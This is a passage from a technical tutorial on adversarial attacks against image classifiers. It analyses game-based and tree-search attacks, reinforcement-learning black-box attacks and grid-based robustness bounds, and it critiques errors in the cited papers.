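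They report higher accuracy on unaltered images with little or no loss of robustness. They also asked people to spot altered images, and the participants almost always missed the smallest changes but sometimes noticed larger ones. Hiding a change in the background therefore matters mainly for larger changes. An attacker can put the smallest changes wherever the classifier is most sensitive, because people are unlikely to notice them.

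## Splitting the attack between a feature player and a pixel player

The attacker first divides an image into features. The feature player then chooses a feature, and the pixel player changes pixels inside it. Wicker and colleagues introduced this game, and Wu and colleagues later changed the reward and the players' aims. In both versions, the classifier is a fixed part of the environment.

### The rules of play

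Play starts from the original image $x$. Suppose it has reached an altered image $x'$. When the feature player names a feature $R$, the image stays the same and the state of the game becomes the pair $(x', R)$. The pixel player then picks a set $X$ of pixel values in $R$ and a direction $s_i$ for each, which is $+1$ for lighter and $-1$ for darker. The next image is

$$x''_i = \begin{cases} x'_i + s_i\,\tau & \text{if } i \in X \\ x'_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

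where $\tau$ is the step size. It is then the feature player's turn again.

Wicker and colleagues move all the chosen values in the same direction, while Wu and colleagues allow a separate direction for each value. In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues changed one pixel per turn and set its values directly to 0 or 1.

The game ends when the classifier outputs the target label, or any wrong label in an untargeted attack. It also ends when the image's distance from $x$ exceeds the perturbation budget. Only the pixel player's move can end the game, because choosing a feature does not change the image.

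Wicker and colleagues argue that any endless run of moves must reach such an ending. Their published rules don't guarantee this, because the pixel player could alternately lighten and darken the same pixel forever. One fix is to forbid moves that bring a value back towards its original, so that the players eventually run out of moves. The examples below use a stricter rule, under which each pixel can change only once.

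### A game with five pixels

Suppose feature A has three pixels and feature B has two. Changing a pixel in A adds 1 to a total, changing a pixel in B adds 1.5, and the label flips when the total reaches 3. The pixel player changes one pixel per turn, and the distance is the number of changed pixels.

| Features named on the first two turns | Total after two changes | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
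| A, A | 2 | 3 |
| A, B (in either order) | 2.5 | 3 |
| B, B | 3 | 2 |

If the players cooperate, the feature player names B twice and the attack needs two changes. If the feature player wants to delay the attack, it names A on the first turn, and the attack then needs three changes. It never needs a fourth, because any three changes add up to at least 3.

A feature player who tosses a fair coin each turn names B twice with probability ¼. The average number of changes is therefore ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 3 = 2.75.

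### What each player wants

Wicker and colleagues define the reward as one divided by the distance between the final image and the original. Their feature player always tries to maximise this reward, so it looks for an adversarial example close to the original. The pixel player can be a cooperator, an adversary or "nature", which draws pixels from the SIFT-based distribution and chooses at random whether to lighten or darken them.

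Wu and colleagues use the distance itself as the reward and leave out the random player. Their pixel player always tries to minimise the distance, while the feature player either cooperates or competes.

| Reward | Feature player's aim | Pixel player's aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1/distance | Short distance | Short distance |
| 1/distance | Short distance | Long distance |
| 1/distance | Short distance | None (random moves) |
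| Distance | Short distance | Short distance |
| Distance | Long distance | Short distance |

The game is zero-sum only in the two rows where the players' aims conflict.

If nothing is random, minimising the distance and maximising its inverse lead to the same choice, because the shortest distance always has the largest inverse. If the pixel player moves at random, the choices can differ when the feature player optimises an average. Suppose naming feature G leads to an adversarial example at distance 2 or 5 with equal probability, while naming feature H always leads to one at distance 3. G has the longer average distance, 3.5, but also the higher average inverse distance, (½ + ⅕)/2 = 0.35 compared with 0.33 for H. A feature player who maximises the average inverse distance picks G, and one who minimises the average distance picks H.

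The same example shows that a random pixel player can produce a distance outside what Wicker and colleagues call the severity interval. The interval runs from the distance found with a cooperative pixel player to the distance found with a hostile one, and they say that the distance found with a random pixel player lies in between. In the example, the feature player names G when the pixel player is cooperative, and the game ends at distance 2. When the pixel player is hostile, the feature player names H, and the game ends at 3. When the pixel player is random, the feature player names G, and an unlucky draw gives 5. The average reward from optimal play does lie between the two extremes, but the result of a single run may not.

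The upper end may also be uninformative about a real image. A hostile pixel player can waste the budget on pixels that hardly matter, or move useful pixels in the wrong direction, so it can probably prevent misclassification for most images. The experiments don't test this, because their pixel player always cooperates. A hostile feature player can obstruct less, since the pixel player still picks the most damaging change within the named feature.

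### Why players need no memory or randomness

A strategy is memoryless if each choice depends only on the current state, not on earlier moves, and deterministic if it makes no random choices. Wicker and colleagues state, without proof, that the feature player needs only memoryless deterministic strategies against all three kinds of pixel player.

*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result for finite turn-based games in which one player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it. The attack game has more possible payoffs than success and failure, but if every play ends, the same conclusion follows by backward induction.

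The value of each state can be computed backward from the images at which play ends, where the payoffs are known and depend only on the final image. One move earlier, the player whose turn it is compares the payoffs of the available moves and picks the best, and that payoff becomes the state's value. Repeating this step gives a value to every earlier state, back to the original image.

In the five-pixel game, suppose one pixel of B has changed and the total is 1.5. If the feature player names B again, the attack needs one more change, and if it names A, the attack needs two more. A cooperative feature player therefore names B, and a competing one names A.

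Memory doesn't help because earlier moves affect the rest of the game only through the current image. If each pixel can change once, comparing the image with the original shows which moves remain. The result would fail if the rules depended on something the image doesn't show. For example, if the attack had to end after ten turns, the players would need to count turns unless the state included the count.

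Randomising doesn't help because the expected payoff of a random choice is a weighted average of its options' payoffs, which can't be better than the payoff of the best option. In the game between defences X and Y and attacks A and B, the designer gained from randomising because the attacker had to choose without seeing the defence. But here the pixel player always sees which feature the feature player has named. Kiefer and colleagues note that deterministic strategies are generally useless when players move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors.

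If the pixel player is nature, its moves are random and only the feature player makes decisions, so the game is a Markov decision process. The backward calculation still works, but it averages over the pixel player's moves instead of choosing the best one.

### Maximum safe radius and feature robustness

Wu and colleagues use the two versions of their game to compute two distances. When the players cooperate, the result is the maximum safe radius, the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example. They search only within distance $d$ of the image, and if they find no adversarial example there, they set the maximum safe radius to a value slightly above $d$.

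With a competing feature player, the result is the feature robustness. Its definition works turn by turn:

$$\mathrm{FR}(x') = \max_{R}\ \min_{x''}\ \big[\, \|x'' - x'\| + \mathrm{FR}(x'') \,\big]$$

The feature player picks $R$ to maximize the total. The pixel player picks the next image $x''$, which can differ from $x'$ only inside $R$, to minimize the total. FR is zero once the image is adversarial. If changes to the named feature can't produce an adversarial example within the search radius, the value is again slightly above $d$.

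The maximum safe radius (MSR) is never larger than the feature robustness of the original image. Every successful attack ends at an adversarial example, and by definition no adversarial example is closer to the original image than the MSR. The sum of the attack's steps is at least the direct distance between its start and end, so it can't be smaller than the MSR. A failed attack counts as slightly more than $d$, which is also at least as large as the MSR. The MSR and feature robustness are equal if the whole image is one feature, because the feature player then has no choice.

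Wu and colleagues illustrate the two distances, measured in changed pixels, with a picture of a cat. Changing two pixels in different features is enough to alter the label. If all the changes must be in one feature, the attack needs three pixels in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. The maximum safe radius is therefore 2, and the feature robustness is 5 if the feature player chooses a single feature.

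They distinguish three cases, which depend on the search radius $d$ and an attacker's budget $\epsilon$ no larger than $d$.

| Condition | Meaning | In the cat picture |
|---|---|---|
| FR > $d$ | At least one feature resists every attack within the search radius | With $d = 4$, changing only the grass never works |
| FR ≤ $\epsilon$ | The attack can succeed whichever feature the feature player names | With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 7$, every feature is vulnerable |
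| MSR ≤ $\epsilon$ < FR ≤ $d$ | Success depends on which features the attacker may change | With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 4$, the attack works in the sky but not in the grass |

If the budget is below the maximum safe radius, no attack can succeed anywhere in the image. With a budget of one pixel, for example, the cat picture is safe.

Wu and colleagues say the existence of adversarial examples is "controllable" in the last case in the table. Whoever decides which features may change has that control. A real attacker would choose the sky or spread the changes across several features, so high feature robustness gives no protection against an attacker who can alter the whole image. The maximum safe radius is the relevant measure for security. Feature robustness shows how much the difficulty of an attack depends on where the changes are made.

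Feature robustness also depends on how the attacker divides the image into features. If all five pixels in the earlier game belonged to one feature, it would fall from 3 to 2, even with the same classifier. Ranking pixels by sensitivity could instead raise the value, because it groups the least influential pixels into one feature, which a competing feature player would probably choose every time. A high value might then reflect the ranking more than any strength of the network.

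### How much the pixel player can change in one turn

The definition of feature robustness lets the pixel player change everything inside the named feature in one turn, so the turn-taking is unnecessary. Whichever feature is named, the pixel player can move directly to the nearest adversarial example that changes only that feature. The feature player therefore can't force a distance greater than the largest of these single-feature distances, and can force at least that distance by naming the corresponding feature every time.

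Wu and colleagues present the single-feature problem as a simpler variant of the full problem, but with such large moves the two have the same answer. This fits the description of feature robustness as a measure of how well individual features resist changes, given in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

Turn-taking can affect how many changes the attack needs if the pixel player changes only one pixel per turn. Suppose features C and D have two pixels each, and the label flips once both pixels of either feature have changed. If the feature player has to stay with one feature, the attack needs two changes. If the feature player can switch, it can force a third change by naming C and then D. If the pixel player could change both pixels of C on the first turn, the attack would again need only two changes. A reported value for this game is therefore clear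 only if the paper specifies how many pixels a move can change.

### What the second player adds

When the players cooperate, one searcher who chooses both the feature and the pixels can do equally well. The cooperative game looks for

$$\min_{R}\ \min_{X,\,s}\ \text{distance} \;=\; \min_{(R,\,X,\,s)}\ \text{distance}$$

at each turn, where the distance is the shortest that the rest of the game can lead to. Minimising over features and then over pixel changes gives the same result as minimising over all combinations at once.

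The same reduction holds for cooperative games in general. If the players share one objective and can see everything, a joint strategy is a strategy for one agent whose actions combine theirs, as *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) explains. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2021) describes cooperative decision processes in the same way. Single-agent learning methods can then solve the game, provided the players coordinate as one decision-maker, a condition that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states.

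The features don't affect the best possible result either. Every pixel belongs to some feature, so cooperating players can reach any combination of changes by naming the right features in turn. As printed, the rules in the paper by Wicker and colleagues allow the pixel player to choose any pixel in the image, whatever the named feature, so the feature player would have no influence over a cooperative or hostile pixel player. Their description of the game restricts the choice to the named feature, which is presumably the intended rule.

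Splitting the attack can even leave the players stuck using more changes than necessary, a problem that a single searcher doesn't have. Suppose the pixel player in the five-pixel game can also change a pixel in the wrong direction, which lowers the total. The feature player always names A, and the pixel player plans to change B's pixels in the wrong direction if B is named. The attack then takes three changes, although two would be enough. The feature player would only lower the total by naming B, and the pixel player's plan for B makes no difference while the feature player keeps naming A. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

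*Bridging MARL to SARL* gives a similar example, a small payoff matrix in which two joint choices are equilibria but only one is best. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a best joint strategy exists when players share a reward, whereas players with different rewards can generally aim only for an equilibrium. A program that solves the cooperative attack game should therefore look for the joint optimum. Working backwards finds it, because the pixel player must pick the best move even at states the feature player currently avoids.

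One practical reason to split the choice is to organise the search. If a program divides an MNIST digit into ten features, it can try a few pixels from each and spend more time on the features that look promising. This doesn't reduce the number of possible changes, and overlapping features such as SIFT keypoints add duplicates because the same pixel can belong to several of them. The benefit depends on whether pixels in the same feature tend to have similar effects. It comes from the grouping and doesn't require a second player, since a single searcher could also choose in two stages.

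The attack needs a second player only when the two players' aims conflict. When the feature player competes with the pixel player, the game defines a new quantity, feature robustness, which a search for the nearest adversarial example doesn't compute.

### Adding up steps or measuring the final distance

The definition of feature robustness adds up the lengths of the steps, while the game's reward is the distance between the final image and the original, so the two can differ. Suppose each change in the five-pixel game has size 0.1 and the feature player always names A, so the attack changes three pixels on separate turns.

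| Distance | Sum of the three steps | Distance of the final image |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 3 |
| L1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two measures agree under L1 as long as no value moves back towards its original, and under L0 as long as no value changes twice. They usually disagree under L2 because changes to different pixels are at right angles, so the direct distance is shorter than the route. The final L2 distance here is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.1^2}$, about 0.17.

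The choice of measure can also affect which attack looks better. For example, one attack might move a single pixel by 0.1 three times, while another moves four pixels by 0.1 once each. The first seems better by the sum of the moves (0.3 versus 0.4), but the second is better by the final L2 distance (0.2 versus 0.3).

The mismatch disappears if the pixel player can make all its changes to a feature in one turn, because only one step is measured. Changing the three pixels of A together is a single L2 step of length 0.17. The original definition of feature robustness allows such combined changes, so its value matches the final distance of an optimal attack.

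However, Wu and colleagues solve a version with a fixed step size, so each value can move by only $\tau$ per turn. Suppose an attack has to move one pixel by 0.2 and another by 0.1, with $\tau = 0.1$. The pixel player can move both pixels on one turn and the first pixel again on the next. The L2 lengths of these steps add up to 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, but the final L2 distance is 0.22. The gap is larger if each turn changes only one pixel, because the steps then add up to 0.3.

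The difference matters when someone compares the result with a budget. With an L2 budget of 0.2, the attack on the three pixels of A succeeds because the altered image is 0.17 from the original. Someone who used the sum of the single-pixel steps, 0.3, would wrongly conclude that restricting the attacker to A keeps the image safe. The budget applies to the final image, so the final distance is the right reward for this game.

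## Searching the game tree for an adversarial example

We can solve the five-pixel game in a few lines by working backward from the finished positions. A real image allows far too many moves for that, so Wicker et al. and Wu et al. explore only part of the game, which they choose using methods from board-game programs.

### How large the tree is

A game tree has the original image at its root, a branch for every move and a node for every position. If the players have about $n$ options per round and a game lasts at most $h$ rounds, the tree has roughly $n^h$ nodes. Both papers estimate $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ nodes for small images such as MNIST digits and $50000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$ for ImageNet photographs.

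Many of these nodes hold the same image, because the order of the changes doesn't affect the result. A player can change 20 pixels in $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ different orders. Even if a program skipped every repeat, there would still be about $3 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels from 1,000. At a billion images per second, checking them all would take about $10^{25}$ years.

Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve the game exactly is polynomial in $d/\tau$, the search radius divided by the step size, and exponential in the number of pixel values. The polynomial's degree can be as high as the number of pixel values, so the time can still grow rapidly with $d/\tau$.

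### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a small part of the tree in memory and extends it where random play has given good results. In the version by Wu and colleagues, each node stores its number of visits $n$, the total distance $r$ returned by the random games played through it, and the best image $e$ found below it. A node may represent a single changed pixel, while its $e$ is the end of a complete attack. Each iteration has four steps:

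1. Selection starts at the root and moves from parent to child until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion adds a child to that node for every available move.
3. A random playout from each new child makes random moves until the attack succeeds or the image leaves the search radius. The distance of the final image from the original is the result.
4. Back-propagation carries the result up to the root. Every node on the way adds 1 to $n$ and the distance to $r$, then updates $e$ from its children. In the cooperative game, it takes the nearest of their images.

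During selection, each child $c$ of a parent $p$ gets the weight

$$v_c = \frac{d\,n_c}{r_c} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_p}{n_c}}$$

The first term is the search radius divided by the child's average distance, so it is high for moves that have led to short attacks. The second term is high for moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search radius is 10 and the parent has 10 visits.

| Child | Visits | Total distance | First term | Second term | Weight |
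|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 3.07 |
| B | 6 | 48 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

The algorithm then draws a child at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks A with probability 3.07/5.20, or about 0.59. If the next playout through A ends at distance 7, A has 5 visits and a total of 27. Its weight falls to 2.83, B's rises to 2.14, and the probability of drawing A becomes 0.57.

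A playout needs only the classifier's label, so the search itself works on a system that returns nothing else. But it has little guidance until some playouts succeed. A failed playout ends just beyond the search radius, so if every playout fails, the first term is close to 1 for every child. Random changes probably seldom flip the label of a large photograph within a small radius. Wicker and colleagues give their playouts some direction by drawing pixels from the SIFT-based distribution.

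Each iteration can also take many classifier queries. If a program divides an MNIST digit into ten equal features and can lighten or darken each pixel, expanding one feature adds about 157 children. Each child needs its own playout, which may query the classifier many times. Wu and colleagues report that an iteration typically takes minutes.

### Whether the search converges

Wu and colleagues take their weights from the upper confidence bound, a rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári applied to tree search in 2006. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the search converges if it always follows the highest-scoring child. The search then spends a shrinking share of its visits on poor moves, and the average result at the parent approaches the value of the best move.

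That proof doesn't cover a search that draws the child at random. Suppose the average distances in the example stay at 5 for A and 8 for B. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the weights approach 2 and 1.25. B keeps getting 38% of the visits, and the parent's average settles near 6.2 instead of 5.

The effect is much stronger in a wide tree. If one child has an average distance of 5 and 156 others have an average of 8, the best child eventually gets only about 1% of the visits, so the search chooses moves almost uniformly at random.

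A weaker argument still works for the cooperative game. Every child always has some chance of selection, so the search will eventually expand the whole finite tree, and the root will then hold the nearest adversarial example that steps of size $\tau$ can reach. Wu and colleagues describe the guarantee as applying once the tree is fully explored. However, any method that eventually tries everything has this guarantee, and it does not cover the result of a search stopped after ten minutes.

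### Committing to a move

The earlier algorithm by Wicker and colleagues stores only the number of visits and the total reward, the sum of the inverse distances. After searching for a while, it makes the child with the highest average reward the new root and continues from there. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes a similar search that disguises who wrote a program. It builds a tree, makes the code change with the highest average classifier score, then builds a new tree from the altered program.

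Committing to moves lets the search go deeper, but it can discard the best attack. Suppose every playout through move P ends at distance 3. Of ten playouts through move Q, one ends at 2 and nine end at 10. The average inverse distance is 0.33 for P and 0.14 for Q, so the algorithm moves to P and stops searching below Q, where the nearer example lies. Searching longer before each move reduces this risk because the algorithm is more likely to find the good continuations of Q. The later version by Wu and colleagues avoids the problem by leaving the root in place and storing the best image found in any playout.

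### Random playouts in the competitive game

When the feature player competes, its nodes store the farthest of their children's best images instead of the nearest. However, the paper does not change the selection formula, which gives more weight to features that lead to short attacks. A competing player would avoid those features.

A more serious problem is that random playouts can underestimate the distance. In the game with the two-pixel features C and D, a competing feature player can force three changes by switching features. But in a random playout, the player may name C twice or D twice, and the playout then finishes after two changes. The search then reports a distance of 2 instead of 3, and corrects the error only after expanding the tree further.

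Wu and colleagues state that the search never returns a value below the correct one in either game. The example contradicts this for the competitive game. Their experiments seem to avoid the problem by searching each feature separately, because an adversarial example confined to one feature does give an upper limit on that feature's distance.

### A* search

The A* algorithm, best known for finding short routes on maps, has no random element. It estimates the total distance of an attack through each unexpanded node, then expands the node with the lowest estimate. Wu and colleagues use it for the cooperative game, with the estimate

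$$f(x') = \|x' - x\| + \frac{m(x')}{\max_{c \neq y}(K_y + K_c)}$$

The first term is the distance covered so far, and the second, the heuristic, estimates the distance still to go. The margin $m(x')$ is the probability of the predicted class $y$ minus that of the runner-up. $K_y$ and $K_c$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the probabilities of $y$ and of another class $c$ can change as the image changes.

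Suppose the top two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.5. If $K_y$ is 2 and every other class has a constant of 3, the margin can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance. The image must therefore move at least 0.1 further before the label changes. If it is already 0.3 from the original, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining distance, and this one meets that condition if the Lipschitz constants are valid. Loose constants keep it admissible but slow the search. With constants of 50, the same margin gives a heuristic of only 0.005, so the algorithm expands nodes almost entirely in order of their distance from the original.

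However, adding the two terms can overestimate the total under L2, because L2 steps usually add up to more than the final distance. Suppose that changing two pixels by 0.1 each produces an adversarial example, at an L2 distance of 0.141. After either pixel has changed, the heuristic might be 0.08, which correctly understates the remaining step of 0.1. But adding the first step of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.18, which is more than 0.141.

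A* could then return a worse example. Another attack that changes three pixels would have a distance of 0.173. As long as the estimates along its path stay below 0.18, the algorithm reaches that attack first and stops.

Under L1, the sum is safe if no pixel moves back towards its original value. Under the same condition, the square root of the sum of the two terms' squares is a safe estimate for L2. In the example, this gives $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.08^2} = 0.128$, which is below 0.141 as required.

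To find attacks quickly, Wu and colleagues also run an inadmissible version of the search that multiplies the heuristic by a constant. Suppose one image is at distance 0.1 with a heuristic of 0.12, and another is at distance 0.2 with a heuristic of 0.05. The estimates are 0.22 and 0.25, so the ordinary search expands the nearer image. Multiplying the heuristic by 10 changes the estimates to 1.3 and 0.7, so the inadmissible search expands the image closer to changing label. This search is likely to find an adversarial example sooner, but that example may not be the nearest. Wu and colleagues used it, rather than Monte Carlo tree search, for their main comparison with other attacks.

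### Nodes at the same depth can lie at different distances

The admissible search also computes a lower bound while it runs. Wu and colleagues claim that all nodes at the same depth are at the same distance from the original image. Once the search has checked every node down to some depth without finding an adversarial example, that depth's distance becomes the lower bound.

The claim is false for most distances. The table shows an image after two steps of size $\tau$ that don't cancel out.

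| Distance | Both steps on one value | One step on each of two values |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | $2\tau$ | $2\tau$ |
| L2 | $2\tau$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$ |
| L∞ | $2\tau$ | $\tau$ |

Each depth of the tree corresponds to a single distance only under the L1 norm. Even then, this doesn't hold if a step reverses an earlier one or if a pixel reaches 0 or 1 partway through a step.

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the search has checked every image down to depth 4 without finding an adversarial example. Four steps on one pixel give an L2 distance of 0.4, but the search hasn't yet checked images with one step on each of five pixels, which are only 0.224 from the original. Reporting 0.4 as a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example would be wrong. The smallest distance at depth 4, which is 0.2, would be a safe bound for the images that the steps can reach.

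Under L∞, depth is almost useless as a measure of the search's progress. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by one step produces an image at distance only $\tau$ but at depth 784. The search would have to go that deep before it could rule out every image at distance $\tau$.

### Alpha-beta pruning

For the competitive game, Wu and colleagues use alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs that skips moves that cannot affect the result. Alpha is the longest distance that the feature player can already force, and beta is the shortest distance that the pixel player can already reach within the current feature. When beta is no greater than alpha, the feature player cannot gain by choosing that feature, so the search skips the rest of it.

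Suppose an image has three features with three possible attacks each, and the search checks them from left to right.

| Feature | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | Skipped | Skipped | At most 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

By choosing feature A, the feature player can force a distance of 3. The first attack in B has distance 2, so the pixel player can hold B to 2 or less, and the search can skip the other two attacks. Feature C raises the result to 4. The search has checked seven of the nine attacks. If it had started with C, it could have stopped after one attack each in A and B and checked only five.

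The full game is too large to search even with pruning. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds and each round has 1,000 possible moves, split evenly among ten features. With the best possible move order, alpha-beta pruning must still check about $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, of the $10^{60}$ final positions. It would save more if both players had equally many options, but here the pixel player has 100 per turn and the feature player has ten.

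The search therefore stops at a chosen depth and uses the distance reached so far. If no pixel moves back, the distance can only grow as the attack continues, so this gives a lower bound. In the five-pixel game, searches of one, two and three rounds give bounds of 1, 2 and 3 changed pixels, and 3 is the correct value.

Wu and colleagues explain the rule for skipping moves but omit it from their pseudo-code, which loops over every feature and every pixel. The pseudo-code also returns the distance of the first position that meets the stopping condition, without comparing the other moves. It should presumably record that distance and continue.

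### When to stop

A* stops when the node with the lowest estimate is an adversarial example. Monte Carlo tree search has no natural stopping point until it has explored the whole tree, so its users set a limit.

One option is a time limit. Wicker and colleagues report limits of 20 seconds for the whole search and 60 seconds for choosing each move, but these figures are probably swapped, since the results table gives a total limit of one minute.

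The other option is to stop when the best distance hasn't improved for $\lceil 1/\epsilon \rceil$ iterations, which both papers call $1/\epsilon$-convergence. Here $\epsilon$ only sets the number of iterations. It isn't a perturbation budget or a measure of how close the result is to the optimum. Wicker and colleagues used values such as 0.1 and 0.05, which correspond to 10 and 20 iterations.

A search can easily go 20 iterations without improving even when a nearer adversarial example exists. If each iteration has a 2% chance of finding one, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 67%. The search would have to wait 149 iterations to reduce the chance of finding none to 5%. The problem also tends to grow during the search, because each improvement leaves fewer nearer examples to find.

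A separate check can sometimes show whether a better attack exists. If the search finds an attack that changes two pixels of an MNIST digit, only a one-pixel attack could be better under L0. Setting each pixel in turn to 0 and to 1 gives at most 1,568 images to test. If none of them fools the classifier, no better attack uses those two values. For an attack on 20 pixels, the same kind of check is as hard as the original problem.

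### Reinforcement learning instead of a tree

Some recent attacks replace tree search with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to choose better ones. One example is RLAB, described in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025).

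RLAB divides a photograph into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. At each step, it ranks the patches by measuring how much adding or removing distortion in each would change the correct class's probability. The agent decides only how many patches to distort, up to eight, and a smaller number of earlier distortions to remove. Its reward is the shift in probability away from the correct class divided by the increase in L2 distance. The agent learns its policy on a separate set of images before the attack.

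Sarkar and colleagues present removing distortions as an alternative to looking ahead. Unlike a chess player, who can't take back a bad move, an attacker can restore a distorted patch and distort another. They say this reduces the work from $N^d$ to $N$, where $N$ is the work for one level of the tree and $d$ is the number of moves a tree search would look ahead.

An exhaustive search to depth $d$ finds the best sequence of that length, while RLAB makes a learned choice at each step with no such guarantee. RLAB can remove a distortion that turned out to be unnecessary, but this doesn't help it find two patches that only work together, because each has no effect when RLAB measures it alone.

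RLAB needs an average of 178 queries to fool ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 401 for Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares to the image. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 12,544 patches, and testing each one separately would take that many evaluations at every step. Sarkar and colleagues appear to count testing all the patches as one query because a graphics processor can run the tests in parallel. If the target's owner charged for every image, an attacker would pay for more than two million queries over 178 such steps.

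Larger patches would reduce the number of queries the analysis needs. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, an image has only 49 patches, and the reported average falls to 114 queries. However, the average L2 distance rises from 2.48 to 63.45, so the changes are no longer slight.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that chooses the change to every pixel in a single action, which ends the game. RIBA therefore has no tree to search and improves this one decision through repeated trials. It trains a new agent for each image, whereas RLAB prepares one in advance.

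The agent consists of an actor and a critic. The actor stores an average and a spread for the change to each pixel value and draws random changes from them. The critic is a small network that learns to predict the reward, which is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times using results it already has, so the attacker does more computation to reduce the number of queries. Using the logarithm in the reward lowered RIBA's average on CIFAR-10 from 579 queries to 107.

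For ImageNet, RIBA computes the perturbation at a resolution of 32 by 32 and enlarges it to the size of the image. This reduces the number of values to set from about 150,000 to 3,072, much as the turn-based game groups pixels into features. The table compares the number of queries RIBA and Square Attack use at the same L∞ budgets. The counts include only successful attacks, but both methods succeeded on at least 99% of images.

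| Dataset and target | Square Attack, mean | Square Attack, median | RIBA, mean | RIBA, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 147 | 67 | 107 | 50 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 221 | 31 | 239 | 66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 204 | 102 | 311 | 79 |

RIBA is clearly better on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on that dataset and network. The ImageNet results are mixed. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, they emphasise RIBA's 22.5% lower median, but its mean is about 50% higher, so some images must take it far longer. For Inception-v3, Square Attack is faster on most images, but RIBA is faster on the most difficult ones.

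RIBA stops at the first image within the budget that fools the classifier, so it doesn't search for the nearest adversarial example and gives no lower bound on its distance. Both RIBA and RLAB need the classifier's probabilities. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) points out that such attacks don't work when the target returns only a label. Monte Carlo tree search can still run then, if its features don't depend on the classifier's scores.

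## What the search can guarantee about a classifier

Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the classifier on it, so every successful search gives a valid upper bound on the maximum safe radius. A lower bound is harder to prove because every image within a certain distance of the original must keep the same label, and a search can test only finitely many of these infinitely many images. Wicker and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, tried to cover the untested images by combining a grid of test images with a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change.

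### From a grid to every image

In a grid image, every value differs from the original by a whole multiple of the step size $\tau$. Neighbouring grid images are the corners of a cell, which is a cube of side $\tau$ in $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The point farthest from the corners is the centre of the cell, and its distance from them is half the cell's diagonal:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(k,\tau), \qquad d(k,\tau) = (n\tau^k)^{1/k}$$

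The number $k$ is 1 for L1 distance and 2 for L2. For L∞, $d(k,\tau)$ is simply $\tau$. An MNIST digit has 784 values, which gives these figures:

| Distance | Diagonal of a cell | Half the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $784\tau$ | $392\tau$ |
| L2 | $28\tau$ | $14\tau$ |
| L∞ | $\tau$ | $\tau/2$ |

Let $r$ be the maximum safe radius and $r_\tau$ the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. The argument by Wu and colleagues has four steps:

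1. Every grid image is an image, so the nearest adversarial example on the grid can't be closer than the nearest one overall. Hence $r \le r_\tau$.
2. The nearest adversarial example overall lies in some cell, so it is within $\frac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$ of a grid image.
3. Assume that the label never changes within that distance of a grid image. The grid image in step 2 then has the same wrong label, so it is adversarial too.
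4. That grid image is at most $r + \frac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$ from the original. Hence $r_\tau \le r + \frac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$.

Together, these steps give

$$r_\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)\ \le\ r\ \le\ r_\tau$$

The error is therefore at most $14\tau$ for MNIST under L2.

Step 3 needs a justification, and the Lipschitz constants provide it. The A* heuristic, which divides the margin $m(x')$ between the top two classes by the largest sum of Lipschitz constants, already gives a distance within which the label can't change. The label is therefore safe near a grid image $x'$ if this distance is at least half the diagonal:

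$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(k,\tau)\ \le\ \frac{m(x')}{\max_{c \neq y}(K_y + K_c)}$$

If the margin is 0.9 and the largest sum of constants is 10, the label can't change within 0.9/10 = 0.09 of the grid image. Under L2, this requires $14\tau \le 0.09$, so $\tau$ can be at most about 0.0064.

Larger Lipschitz constants require a smaller $\tau$ and therefore more grid images. Wu and colleagues write at one point that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the constant, which is backwards. As they acknowledge, the argument doesn't extend to L0, because an image can be very close to a grid image in every value and still differ from it in all 784.

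The Lipschitz constants are also hard to obtain without access to the network. Wu and colleagues describe their method as mainly black-box, given a Lipschitz constant that need not be tight. But querying a classifier shows only how fast its output changes between the images tested, and the output might change faster elsewhere. They suggest CROWN as one way to estimate the constant, but CROWN analyses the network layer by layer and needs its architecture and parameters.

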